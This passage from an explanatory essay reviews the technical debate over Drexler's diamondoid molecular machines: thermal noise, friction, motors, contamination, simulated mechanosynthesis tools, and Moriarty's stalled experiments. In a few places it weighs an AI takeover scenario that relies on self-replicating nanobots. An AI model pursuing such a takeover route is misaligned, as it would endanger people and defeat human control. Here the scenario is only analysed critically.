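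These are typical distances, and a part sometimes moves much further. The displacements along any one direction follow a bell curve, which gives the fraction of time a part is more than half a bond length (0.077 nanometres) out of place. The table also includes the same parts at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

| Stiffness | Temperature | Typical spread | More than half a bond out of place |
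|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.020 nm | about 1 time in 6,000 |
| 1 N/m | 300 K | 0.064 nm | about 1 time in 4 |
| 10 N/m | 77 K | 0.010 nm | about 1 time in 10 trillion |
| 1 N/m | 77 K | 0.033 nm | about 1 time in 55 |

The last column shows how steeply the risk depends on stiffness, but it is not an error rate. Whether a tool half a bond out of place reacts with the wrong atom depends on how far apart the possible targets are and how strongly each one attracts it. In 1997, *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, a sympathetic article in MIT Technology Review, put the tolerable error rate for building an assembler below one in a billion.

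Jones accepted the formula and wrote that *Nanosystems* sets out the right framework for this kind of calculation. Drexler had used it to show that the tip of a molecular arm could stay within less than an atom's width of its target. Jones called this necessary, because an arm that strayed further could not pick out one atom from its neighbours, but not obviously sufficient. Drexler had applied the calculation to a single device, and a working machine has many moving parts that must fit together while all of them shake. Jones had also looked at simulations by Nanorex, a company that made design software for molecular machines. The parts wobbled visibly even though the software held the structures still at certain fixed points, which in a real machine would be mountings that also wobble.

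Wobbly mountings make a tool less steady because the flexibilities of springs joined end to end add up. Ten components in a row, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, behave like one component of 1 newton per metre. A machine made of ten such parts, each of which wanders by 0.02 nanometres, could therefore have a tool that wanders by 0.064 nanometres. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle called thermal noise "a significant design constraint" and asked for stiffness in every component between the tool and the workpiece.

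One remedy is to make the parts thicker. A rod's resistance to bending grows with the fourth power of its width and falls with the cube of its length, which is why the arm in *Nanosystems* is so stubby. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and has about four million atoms, not counting a base, a power supply or controls. By the same rule, an arm shrunk tenfold in every direction bends ten times more easily, which limits how small a precise assembler can be.

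Cooling is another remedy. Michael Vassar, who later became president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered all six challenges in a comment that another reader posted for him. On this one, he noted that low temperatures always reduce thermal noise. However, the spread falls only with the square root of the temperature. Cooling could work in a factory but not for a device in someone's bloodstream, which has to operate at body temperature, 310 K.

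A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* made a stronger point for the proponents, noting that scanning probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades, so thermal noise does not always prevent precise positioning. However, a microscope tip is mounted on benchtop apparatus, while an assembler's arm would need the same steadiness from a support a few dozen nanometres thick.

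Later readings of *Nanosystems* have mostly supported Drexler on this point. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, worked through the chapter on positional uncertainty, found the mathematics sound, and agreed that quantum effects add little uncertainty for stiff parts more than a nanometre across. Rintamaki, who was planning experiments at Stanford to test Drexler's ideas, concluded that the real concern was friction rather than positional uncertainty.

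### Friction and heat

As a machine shrinks, its surface area grows relative to its volume, so the forces between its surfaces matter more. Micrometre-scale machines built on silicon chips often fail because their parts rub or stick together permanently. Drexler's supporters expected diamondoid machines to avoid this because their parts would have perfect surfaces with no dirt between them. In 1999 Freitas argued that such parts are better thought of as gliding through a field of force than as sliding. He estimated that a bearing with a radius of 2 nanometres, turning a million times a second, would lose 0.000004 picowatts, while a medical nanorobot would use between 1 and 1,000 picowatts in all. He also expected no gradual wear, because on this scale the first atom knocked out of place counts as a breakdown.

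Jones agreed that clean diamond surfaces have very little friction by everyday standards, especially if their rows of atoms don't line up. But he compared the friction estimates in Drexler's *Nanosystems* with simulations of sliding surfaces that Harrison and colleagues had published in 1992, which followed the motion of each atom. He wrote that the estimates "turn out to be much too low", though he did not say by how much.

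Friction at this scale gradually converts a machine's intended motion, such as the turning of a shaft, into random vibrations of its atoms, which are heat. This happens whenever bonds stretch far enough that they stop behaving like ideal springs. Jones worried about the total heat, because the proposed machines pack a large area of moving surface into a small space and run at high power. The heat would make it easier for surfaces to rearrange.

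Freitas and Merkle replied in 2008 that experimenters had demonstrated superlubricity, in which friction nearly vanishes between rigid surfaces whose atoms don't line up. They thought this could greatly reduce friction in "properly designed rigid nanomachinery". Jones objected to the word "rigid" because diamond parts a few nanometres across, unlike large blocks, are rather floppy at room temperature. He asked for simulations of friction in such parts.

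Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, carried out simulations of this sort. Hogg worked at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, the organisation where Freitas and Merkle had been when they answered Jones. The obvious method is to set a simulated rotor spinning and wait for it to slow down, but a good bearing slows so gradually that the computer may never get that far. Hogg and his colleagues instead measured how much the rotor's speed jittered. The random pushes from surrounding atoms that make the speed fluctuate are also what slows the rotor down, and a standard result in physics, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, connects the two:

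σ² = 2kTJγ

Here σ is the strength of the random pushes, J is the rotor's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in spin), and γ is the rate at which its spin dies away. A short simulation gives σ, the formula then gives γ, and multiplying γ by J gives the drag.

They first tried the method on one carbon nanotube turning inside another, a system other researchers had already studied. The jitter in the first tenth of a nanosecond gave a γ of 0.45 per nanosecond, in good agreement with the 0.40 they got by waiting ten times longer for the tube to slow down. The drag was 2.9 × 10^−33 kg m²/s.

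In their second bearing, a diamond rotor of 200 carbon atoms hangs inside a diamond housing, with a short straight chain of carbon atoms at each end as the axle. The rotor turns around single bonds in these chains, so the bearing has no sliding surfaces. The whole structure has 10,345 atoms. In simulations lasting 5 nanoseconds, the rotor did not slow noticeably, and from its jitter Hogg and colleagues calculated that it would take about 70 nanoseconds to lose most of its spin. Its drag was 2.4 × 10^−35 kg m²/s, about 1/120 that of the nested tubes.

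Drag matters more at higher speeds, because the power lost to it rises with the square of the rate of turning. At Freitas's million turns a second, either bearing would lose a negligible amount. *Nanosystems* also describes machinery that cycles a billion times a second, and at that rate each pair of nested tubes would give off about 0.1 picowatts. A million pairs in every cubic micrometre would produce roughly 100 kilowatts of heat per cubic centimetre, which is about the most that Drexler's proposed cooling system could remove. At the same density, the single-bond bearings would produce about one kilowatt. Jones was therefore right that small amounts of friction could add up to a serious problem, but a better bearing or a slower machine would bring it under control. Vassar had predicted something like this in his comment. He expected some of the designs in *Nanosystems* to fail, and thought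 the fix would be a redesign or a machine that ran two or three times slower.

Hogg and his colleagues acknowledged that nobody could make the new bearing. They had chosen a stiff, symmetrical structure partly because it was easy to simulate, and they warned that the method might be less accurate for softer or less regular structures. The drag figure is for one bearing turning freely, not for gears pressing against each other or a tool pushing on a workpiece.

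### The unfinished motor

A nanofactory needs a source of power, and *Nanosystems* contains a design for an electric motor. The claimed output of a cubic centimetre of these motors is about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station. Jones found the idea ingenious. The motor is a Van de Graaff generator working backwards. The generator uses a moving belt to carry charge and build up a voltage, while Drexler's motor uses a voltage to put charge on a rotor and pull it round.

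Drexler had given only an outline, and Jones thought that filling in the details multiplied the difficulties. The rotor picks up charge by passing close to materials that hold their electrons more or less tightly, but Drexler had not specified the materials. Metals would be an obvious choice, but their surfaces are especially likely to rearrange. Metal parts would stick if they touched, so in Drexler's design the electrons jump across a narrow gap, an effect called tunnelling. The current falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of gap, so it drops by about a third if thermal noise widens the gap by 0.02 nanometres, and by more than three quarters if the gap widens by 0.064 nanometres.

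Jones asked for a design that specified every atom, but the replies offered substitutes. Vassar thought other motors must be possible, since one person had come up with this one early in the field's history. He also thought a factory could do without motors by pushing on long diamond or nanotube rods from outside. Wang suggested supplying energy by laser. These are sensible ways to run a machine on a laboratory bench, but they are no use for a replicator that has to operate on its own, because it needs a power source it can carry and build copies of.

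### Taking in molecules without letting in dirt

Drexler used the term "eutactic environment" for the perfectly ordered interior of his machines, which no stray molecule could enter. But a machine that makes things needs openings for raw material and products, and Jones knew, like anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment, that openings cause most of the problems.

*Nanosystems* includes a sketch of a "molecular mill" that would admit only chosen molecules. The main evidence that this could work is that pumps in cell membranes do something similar. Jones answered that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they are not very selective. A calcium pump occasionally lets through the wrong ion without harming the cell. He asked for a rigid valve that would admit one kind of molecule and exclude water and oxygen "with 100% efficiency".

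Perfect purity was too much to ask. Jones himself told a commenter that thermodynamics forbids it, because the energy required becomes infinite as the last impurity disappears. Before that point, though, the energy rises very slowly. Each tenfold improvement in purity raises the minimum by only about 0.06 electronvolts per contaminant removed, so thermodynamics does not rule out an extremely clean supply.

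Another commenter proposed a target of "six sigma", which in industry means 3.4 failures per million. A valve that handled a billion molecules to that standard would fail about 3,400 times, and each failure could ruin a tool. The filter would have to be thousands of times better and stay that way as its openings clogged. Wang's solution to clogging was to have many channels and replace the blocked ones.

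Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2008 that a nanorobot's gears would be safe inside sealed housings, and that manufacturers routinely make things in one environment for use in another. Jones accepted the second point for products such as computer chips, which are made in ultra-clean factories and work well in ordinary offices. But only electrical signals go in and out of a chip, while a nanobot would have to exchange molecules with its surroundings. This seems to be the most serious of the six challenges for a free-living replicator, and critics returned to it in 2023 when considering machines that feed on open air.

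### From soft machines to hard ones

Even if all these parts were possible, someone would have to make the first ones, and Jones described two proposed routes. Freitas wanted to build diamond structures directly with scanning probe microscopes, and Jones cited Moriarty's critique of one such scheme to illustrate the difficulties. Drexler still preferred the route in his 1981 paper, from soft biological machines to hard ones.

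Jones liked the first half of Drexler's route, which was close to his own programme, but could not see how the second half would work. The soft machines need water and flexibility, while the hard ones need a vacuum and stiffness. Jones wrote that without a concrete proposal for getting from one to the other, there was nothing to judge.

Vassar took this challenge to mean that nobody could do it because nobody had. That is not quite fair, because Jones had given a reason to expect trouble, though he did not claim to have proved anything. He told the charity evaluator GiveWell in *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* that it was completely unclear how anyone would make the transition, but also impossible to rule it out on specific technical grounds.

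The two sides disagreed about why so little had happened. Wang blamed a shortage of money and the risk to a scientist's career. Jones answered that governments were spending heavily on basic nanoscience, but few scientists had chosen to use the money to pursue Drexler's ideas. He compared the field with DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA strands as building material. It too had started with a few pioneers and no large programme, yet in 2006 he found more than 500 papers that cited a single article from 1998. Jones also recalled the Nottingham physicist Laurence Eaves telling proponents that he didn't see any "show-starters", after they had explained that one problem after another was not a showstopper.

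### Nanobots in the body

In June 2008, Jones made his case to a wider readership in a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) compared the gap between existing nanotechnology and the nanobots of futurists to the gap between a horse-drawn buggy and a spacecraft. He expected useful and even transformative products from the field, but nothing like what the futurists hoped for, at least not in the next century.

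Freitas and Merkle sent Spectrum a short letter with nine numbered points. The magazine did not print it, so the Foresight Institute published it. Freitas and Merkle called Jones's difficulties "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" and said they had known about these and many others for years. They answered parts of the 2005 list with points about graphite, superlubricity and sealed housings. They also argued that diamondoid motors, unlike the motors in cells, do not need thermal noise to run. Jones agreed, and said this was the difficulty, because thermal noise is unavoidable in a warm body and can only disturb a diamond motor, while it drives a biological one.

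Jones also disagreed with Freitas and Merkle about how diamond would behave in the blood, where proteins stick to most foreign surfaces. Freitas and Merkle argued that engineers can control this, and that diamond particles are chemically inert and harmless to the body. Jones agreed that diamond is inert, but said that diamond-like coatings on medical implants are safe because albumin, a common blood protein, sticks to them before the proteins that cause clotting. Other coatings repel proteins well in a test tube but much less well in a living animal, and nobody fully understood why. Proteins on its surface would not stop a nanobot from entering the bloodstream, but a device that has to pass molecules through small openings would have trouble if proteins covered those openings.

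The last of the nine points was about how much research had been done. Jones had written of fifteen years of intense research, and Freitas and Merkle said that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years" of it. Jones replied that both of them had held research jobs in exactly this area, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited the 1990 report on moving xenon atoms. Thousands of physicists had learned to push atoms around on surfaces, which any microscope-based route would require, but hardly anyone had tried to build machine parts out of diamond. The slow progress by 2008 was therefore some evidence that the work was hard, but not much evidence about how a large team would do.

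Jones had also suggested that devices that worked only in the cold and in a vacuum would have almost no economic importance. Readers of *The hard limits of hard nanotech* disagreed, because a cold, airless factory could make products that work anywhere. One of them added that nanotechnology with such limits would not be much of a threat to human survival, and another answered that it could still produce weapons. The limits matter a great deal to the takeover scenario, because a factory that needs refrigeration and vacuum pumps stays in one place, where people can find it and switch it off.

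At the end of his 2009 reply, Jones wrote that none of his objections proved physical impossibility. He added that something is not likely just because the laws of physics allow it.

### Two outside reviews

Two organisations with no stake in the dispute examined it. The first was the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The 2003 law required them to assess only whether molecular self-assembly was feasible, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that it was, for materials and fairly simple devices. The committee also chose to consider the larger question of whether people could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

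The committee found the question hard to evaluate because experimenters had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but building the machines he described would require tools that did not yet exist. The committee compared his work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the theory of space rockets in 1903. The comparison was favorable in that Tsiolkovsky was right, but the committee also mentioned studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

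The committee gave no verdict on feasibility. It wrote that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that nobody could yet say which research would lead there. It gave no date for molecular manufacturing. The closest it came was a calculation that chip features would shrink to the size of an atom in about 40 years if manufacturers kept halving their dimensions every five. It recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory. The Foresight Institute took this as encouragement and announced the report under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

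Nine years later the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell, considered whether the technology was dangerous enough to deserve a donor's attention. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) is a brief survey, based largely on interviews with Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Drexler's collaborator Chris Phoenix and the scientist Adam Marblestone. Open Philanthropy did not try to judge the technical arguments itself. It noted that the National Academies had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but had still declined to rely on them.

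GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle. The people it interviewed generally thought some form of it was feasible, though Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials and Jones doubted the step from soft machines to hard ones. In his interview, Jones also said that manufactured nanomachines were unlikely to outperform living organisms at what those organisms already do. This goes against the last claim the takeover scenario depends on, that a diamondoid replicator would beat living cells. Asked what he would do with £100 million, Jones mentioned soft molecular machines, fuels for them, and perhaps something like an artificial bacterium, which he admitted would resemble grey goo in some ways.

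GiveWell's interviewees thought grey goo was a remote possibility, or at least a less urgent one than ordinary weapons made in nanofactories. They disagreed more about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought dangerously powerful technology might take less than a decade to develop, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, while Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone thought it was further away. All of them considered it extremely unlikely that dangerous capabilities would surprise a close observer of the field, barring a secret crash programme. GiveWell found no focused research effort under way in 2015, so Drexler and Phoenix's condition for their estimate was not met.

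## From simulated tools to stalled experiments on diamond, 2003–2013

Freitas and Merkle had started work on the first step towards a diamond-based factory several years before Jones published his six challenges. They began informally in the autumn of 2000, when both worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. The effort grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group that had 25 participants in four countries by 2010. On its website, the group describes a factory that would take in natural gas, propane or acetylene and get its electricity and cooling from outside.

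The group planned first to show that a tool could build diamond by mechanosynthesis, then to assemble complicated structures under computer control, then to run many such operations in parallel, and finally to build a nanofactory. According to titotal, the timetable called for completing the first three stages by 2023 and building commercial nanofactories by 2030. Those dates assumed funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. The group valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $200,000 a year up to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, and most of the increase came from one British grant. The missed dates are therefore weak evidence against the plan. The first stage is more informative because people attempted it.

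### The dimer that stayed on the tool

In 2002 Merkle and Freitas designed a molecular tool to put a carbon dimer, a pair of bonded carbon atoms, on a diamond surface. The tool is a small cage of carbon and hydrogen called triadamantane, with two of its carbon atoms replaced by silicon or germanium. The dimer bridges those two atoms. Carbon usually bonds more strongly to carbon than to silicon or germanium, so they expected that when the tool touched bare diamond and pulled away, its bonds to the dimer would break first.

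David Mann, Freitas, Merkle and a colleague tested the idea by simulation in 2004. Freitas's patent on the tool, Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, gives the full results. The team modelled a slab of 160 carbon atoms with a bare top and 40 hydrogen atoms capping the underside. They used density functional theory to calculate the system's energy with the loaded tool above the surface, with the dimer bonded to both tool and surface, and with the empty tool withdrawn and the dimer left behind. These and related simulations took more than 50,000 processor-hours.

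| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when the dimer bonds to the diamond | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw the tool and leave the dimer | 5.38 eV | 4.35 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw the tool with the dimer still on it | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Dimers left on the surface in five simulated attempts | 0 | 1 |

The dimer bonds easily to the diamond and gives off energy, but leaving it there when the tool pulls away is harder. A microscope can supply 4 or 5 eV by pulling, but pulling does not determine which bonds break. Taking the dimer back requires less energy than leaving it, by 1.85 eV for silicon and 0.66 eV for germanium. The team had not expected this, and concluded that the tools were better at removing dimers than at depositing them.

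They also simulated how the atoms would move as the tool was pulled upwards, with five runs for each version. The silicon tool kept its dimer every time and the germanium tool kept it four times out of five. The team put germanium's success rate at about 20%, but one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 70%. Each run also lasted only a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Moving a tip by even 0.2 nanometres in that time means pulling it at 200 metres a second, millions of times faster than a real microscope would, and a slower pull gives the atoms more time to follow the path that needs less energy.

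The team argued that germanium's shortfall was small compared with the system's 17 eV of internal energy. titotal wondered where this figure came from. At room temperature, the 200-odd atoms in the model have about 0.08 eV of heat energy each, which adds up to roughly that amount. Very little of it is available at any one bond, so the comparison does not explain why the one attempt succeeded.

Success with one dimer would also not guarantee success with the next. A dimer alone on clean diamond has only one wrong position to settle in, and it slips out of that position almost at once. In the team's simulations, a second dimer beside the first had 19 wrong positions, five of which would trap it at room temperature. A third dimer had 35, including ten traps. To avoid the nearest trap, a tool has to place the second dimer to within about 0.05 or 0.07 nanometres, depending on which of its two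 atoms is measured. Heat shakes the dimer by 0.03 nanometres on the silicon tool and 0.05 on the germanium tool. The germanium tool's weaker bonds help it release the dimer but also hold the dimer less steadily, and the team called the tool's accuracy "only marginally adequate".

Loaded tools can also spoil one another. If two dimers meet, the tools can fuse into one useless molecule. The calculated barrier is nearly 2 eV, which would make this extremely rare at room temperature, but the team warned that its method exaggerates barriers in such reactions. A loaded tool can also tear two hydrogen atoms from its neighbour's cage, which is a more definite problem. The barrier is 0.48 eV, low enough for tools held together in the right position to react tens of thousands of times a second. A factory could avoid both reactions by keeping its tools apart, but a chemist making the first tools in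 a flask would have to find another way to protect them.

Exposure to air is a worse problem for the tool. The patent estimates that a loaded tool at the temperature of liquid nitrogen would last about 1,000 seconds in a vacuum some 60 billion times thinner than the atmosphere, which good laboratory chambers can reach. If every collision with a gas molecule ruins the tool, as the patent assumes, the same formula gives a lifetime of a few tens of nanoseconds in open air.

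*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), the follow-up that Wang had pointed out to Jones, reported much more encouraging results. The researchers raised the tool in steps and followed the atoms' motion at each step. The germanium tool now worked at temperatures up to 300 K, while the silicon tool worked at 80 K but was uncontrollable at 300 K. A tin version deformed after use. The germanium tool also placed a second dimer a short distance from the first and fitted a third into the gap between them. Placing the third dimer tolerated an error of only 0.03 nanometres along the surface trough where the dimers sit, though adding a crossbar to the tool's handle halved the shaking.

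titotal found it "very weird and unlikely" that the tool should leave its dimer in the higher-energy position every time. It is not impossible, because the pull supplies energy and the outcome depends on which bonds give way first, not only on the energies at the start and end. But both studies used the same software and the same kind of approximation, and the germanium tool went from failing most of the time to working reliably. The predicted result evidently depended a good deal on how the researchers simulated the pull, which is a reason to want an experiment.

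In a three-year study finished in 2007, Freitas and Merkle proposed nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for removing hydrogen, adding carbon, capping the surface again, and making and recharging the tools. They also calculated the side reactions they thought plausible. The study was the most detailed reply yet to Smalley's complaint about a very short list of reactions, and it gave experimenters specific predictions to test.

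### Moriarty's letter

Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who had rejected Smalley's fat-fingers argument, had been moving molecules with scanning probes for about ten years. In 2004 he criticised Drexler's ideas at a public event in London. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which promoted and studied molecular manufacturing, asked him to elaborate. Moriarty replied with an eight-page letter, which Jones introduced that December in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on Soft Machines.

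Much of the letter was about how to hold the tool. A cage of a few dozen atoms is too small for any instrument to grip, so Freitas had proposed growing a handle on it. Chemists would make the cages in bulk and attach them to a surface with the dimer facing down. They would then grow diamond on each cage from a hot gas, forming an upside-down pyramid with the cage at its tip, and snap the finished tool off the surface. Moriarty doubted that the diamond would grow in that shape. Phoenix had written that experimenters had already grown diamond on other molecules. Moriarty replied that they had grown crystals from seeds, but not inverted pyramids, and called any suggestion otherwise "at best misleading".

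Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, lowering a broken microscope tip onto one of the cages and letting the two bond. Freitas had called the result an inferior tool because nobody could control how many cages stuck to the tip or at what angle. Moriarty agreed and thought this was a serious defect in a tool meant to place atoms exactly.

Moriarty worried more generally about the sequence of operations. An empty tool picks up a new dimer as acetylene (two carbon atoms and two hydrogen atoms), and a different tool must then remove the hydrogen. Moriarty asked how anyone would bring one tool to exactly the right spot on the other, and called even this basic reaction "practically near-impossible". He set out a seven-step cycle in which the operator has to put one tip down, pick up another and find the same few atoms again. Microscopes with two tips existed, but he thought it "hopelessly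 optimistic" to expect even a basic version of the cycle within five years.

He also had first-hand experience of the "sticky fingers" problem. His group pushed buckyballs, football-shaped molecules of 60 carbon atoms, across silicon at room temperature, and he had lost count of the experiments that ended when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. Of the 2004 simulation he wrote that a "20% success rate in a simulation does not bode well for an experiment". Even if every failure left the tool and surface unharmed, so that the operator could try again, a part with a million atoms would need about 2.5 million attempts. At one attempt a minute, that would take nearly five years, not counting the time to check each result.

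Phoenix and Moriarty also disagreed about what counted as mechanosynthesis. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University had pressed a silicon tip onto a silicon surface, pulled out a single atom and put it back, without applying a voltage. Freitas's patent cites this as the first purely mechanical bond formation at a chosen place on a silicon surface. Phoenix was willing to treat a bare microscope tip as a molecular tool, but Moriarty was not, because Drexler and Merkle had proposed tools with a known chemical structure, chosen for a particular reaction. The Osaka experiment shows that force alone can break and make strong bonds at a chosen site, but it does not test whether a designed tool behaves as its designers predict.

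The programmer Hal Finney, one of the readers who joined in, thought Moriarty was asking the wrong question. He argued that *Nanosystems* describes a mature technology, so the blunt tips of 2005 are no argument against its reactions. That is a good defence of the claim that the machines are physically possible, but it doesn't help anyone build the first one. Moriarty complained that when he questioned a particular reaction, Drexler answered that other reactions would work. Jones added that each system the proponents tried and discarded took them further from a machine that could build almost anything.

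Soft Machines published the full 56-page correspondence in January 2005. By then Moriarty and Freitas had agreed to continue in private as collaborators. Moriarty wrote that the debate had made him a firmer critic of Drexler's larger vision, but that he would try one or two steps in the laboratory if someone found a plausible way to do them. He warned that success with a single cycle would not "open the flood gates", since even *Nanosystems* did not explain how to get from one cycle to a factory.

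### Ten months on diamond

Three years later Moriarty had the money to try. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded him £1.53 million (about $3 million at the time) over five years, according to a press release from the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008). The work would begin in October 2008 with one postdoctoral researcher, four doctoral students and a new low-temperature microscope in an ultra-high vacuum. Freitas and Merkle were partners, along with diamond specialists from two British universities and one in Australia. The team planned to test the reactions in Freitas and Merkle's toolset by pulling hydrogen off diamond, adding carbon and putting hydrogen back. Jones and the National Research Council had both asked for experiments of this kind.

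The team never got as far as testing a tool. Moriarty told titotal, whose 2023 essay is the source for most of this account, that they spent ten months on diamond and "got no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. They needed an atomic force microscope to drive reactions by force and to measure that force. They also needed to see individual atoms to choose where to put a dimer and to tell whether it had stayed there.

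The microscope's tip was one obstacle. It gives sharp images only when it ends in a suitable arrangement of atoms, and it often loses that arrangement when it touches something. On silicon, the operator can quickly repair the tip by applying a voltage pulse or pushing it into the surface, which coats its end with fresh silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this. The team had to take out the diamond, repair the tip on a piece of metal, and then return to the diamond, where the tip might soon fail again.

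Preparing the diamond surface was also difficult. Researchers clean silicon by passing a current through it until it reaches about 1,200°C and then letting it cool, which routinely leaves wide, atomically flat terraces. Moriarty said that a good diamond surface takes far more work. The simulations had started with a clean, flat surface on which the position of every atom was known, but the experimenters could not reliably produce or even see one.

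The team's inexperience may also have contributed. Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) recalled in a later grant proposal, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, that the group had never used this kind of force microscopy in a vacuum when the project began. They were learning the technique on one of the most difficult surfaces available. Another group published atom-by-atom force images of diamond in 2010, so the problem could be solved, though Moriarty knew of no earlier success.

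The failure shows that the direct route was very hard for one university team with the microscopes of 2008 and a few million dollars, but not that it is impossible. Nobody made the germanium tool or brought it near a surface, so the failure is not evidence that the tool would have kept its dimer, and Freitas and Merkle's calculations remained untested. A better tool design would not have solved Moriarty's problems, which were with the microscope and the sample.

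The effect of more money is harder to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* argued that funding was probably not the main obstacle, because if Moriarty could win a grant for these experiments, others could too, and good results would attract more funding. His grant shows that a public funder would support the work when an established experimenter proposed it. But it paid for only one team, and when that team gave up on diamond after ten months, no other group in the collaboration was doing experiments.

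### Silicon instead

Moriarty's team spent most of the remaining four years on silicon, where they made much better progress. The atoms on one common silicon surface pair up into dimers, and each dimer tilts so that one atom is higher than the other. The researchers placed the tip above the lower atom, switched off the control that normally keeps the tip at a safe distance, and brought it closer while recording the force on it. At a certain distance the signal jumped, and the force followed a different curve as the tip withdrew, because the dimer had tipped the other way.

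The flip required no voltage, so the team had changed the angles of chosen bonds with mechanical force alone. It neither added material to the surface nor removed any, and in that respect it was a smaller step than the Osaka experiment of 2003. Its value was in controlling and measuring a single bond. By 2015 the group had published 17 papers on force microscopy and had begun to automate tip repair.

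The experience made Moriarty more confident about the basic chemistry but not about factories. In their 2015 proposal, Moriarty and his colleagues called precise chemistry driven purely by mechanical force "a demonstrably valid process", but said they still criticised the scheme Drexler had built around it. They wanted to make a nanoparticle one atom at a time, which would be the first three-dimensional object built that way. They planned to use compounds such as gallium arsenide, which electronics companies already used, rather than diamond.

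Moriarty had explained his doubts about diamond to GiveWell in *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*. He thought silicon looked more promising because its surfaces are easier to prepare. He optimistically estimated that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, using a method that could not be scaled up. He considered anything more advanced extremely unlikely before then. In an earlier interview reported by IEEE Spectrum, he had hoped that by 2040 a computer could build such structures without a human operator. The Foresight Institute took this as support for key parts of Drexler's proposal, but acknowledged that he did not expect it to lead to large products or swarms of medical nanorobots.

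Moriarty's grant ended in 2013, and titotal, who found hardly any later published work on diamond mechanosynthesis, concluded that the field was fairly dead, though it might revive. But work had continued inside a private company. A biographical note in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* records that Damian Allis, the chemist who later worked with Hogg on molecular bearings, joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer in Ottawa, bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), including Freitas and Merkle, reported that the company had placed carbon dimers by mechanical force on silicon rather than diamond.

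## The 2023 case against a diamond-based replicator

Smalley, Jones and Moriarty were arguing with Drexler and his allies, so they mostly discussed factories and laboratory tools. In 2023 two pseudonymous critics addressed Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the machines must survive outdoors and replicate unaided. One, a blogger with a knowledge of chemistry, argued on LessWrong that grey goo was not worth worrying about, though AI might be dangerous in other ways. The other, titotal, published an essay on "diamondoid bacteria" that September.

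The blogger defined nanobots as microscopic self-copying machines that work in a fundamentally different way from all living things and outperform them as a result, so an engineered germ would not count. This definition is strict, but the scenario needs a machine that meets it, because there would be no point in building a diamond replicator that was no better than a bacterium.

### Chemistry in a sealed machine

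Any machine that copies itself has many internal parts, and parts this small tend to stick to one another. In a living cell, water fills the gaps and weakens the attraction. The blogger concluded that without a liquid the parts would clump and stop moving. A vacuum would be even worse, because the machine has to keep taking in raw material and passing it between compartments. Each transfer lets in some gas, and pumping it out would take more energy than a machine competing with bacteria could spare.

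The point about clumping doesn't fit Drexler's designs very well, because bearings and housings hold the parts in place, as in the diamond rotor that Hogg and his colleagues simulated. The point about vacuum is stronger, though leaks are a bigger difficulty than energy. In ordinary air, about three billion molecules a second strike every square nanometre of a surface, so an open pore of that size would fill a bacterium-sized vacuum in about a hundredth of a second. Pumping a slow leak of a million molecules a second out of a good vacuum takes at least 0.1 picowatts, which is less than 1% of what a solar-powered machine two micrometres across might collect. But any of those molecules could ruin a tool before the pump removed the molecule. A machine that uses air as raw material also has to keep its intake open, and air contains about 500 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide.

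Diamond needs the vacuum because the carbon added to it must arrive in a high-energy form, such as a fragment with an unpaired electron, which would not last outside a vacuum. Diamond's atoms hardly ever move once they have bonded, so a machine working at ordinary temperatures can add carbon only through a reaction that releases energy. Outside a vacuum, the fragments would also attack any enzyme that might have made them. Heating the growing diamond would not help, because something the size of a cell can't keep one part of itself much hotter than the rest.

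The blogger pointed out that the simulated tools for placing carbon on diamond also require a high vacuum. Freitas's patent supports this, since its formula gives a loaded tool a lifetime of tens of nanoseconds in open air. This is a serious objection to a free-living replicator and to the step in which proteins in a beaker build the first diamond parts, but not to a factory with vacuum pumps.

### Do the tools have to be floppy?

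A replicator outdoors has to pick one kind of molecule after another out of a mixture to capture energy and split carbon dioxide. Enzymes do this by changing shape to close around the right molecule. Similar movements let them use a reaction that releases energy to drive one that needs it.

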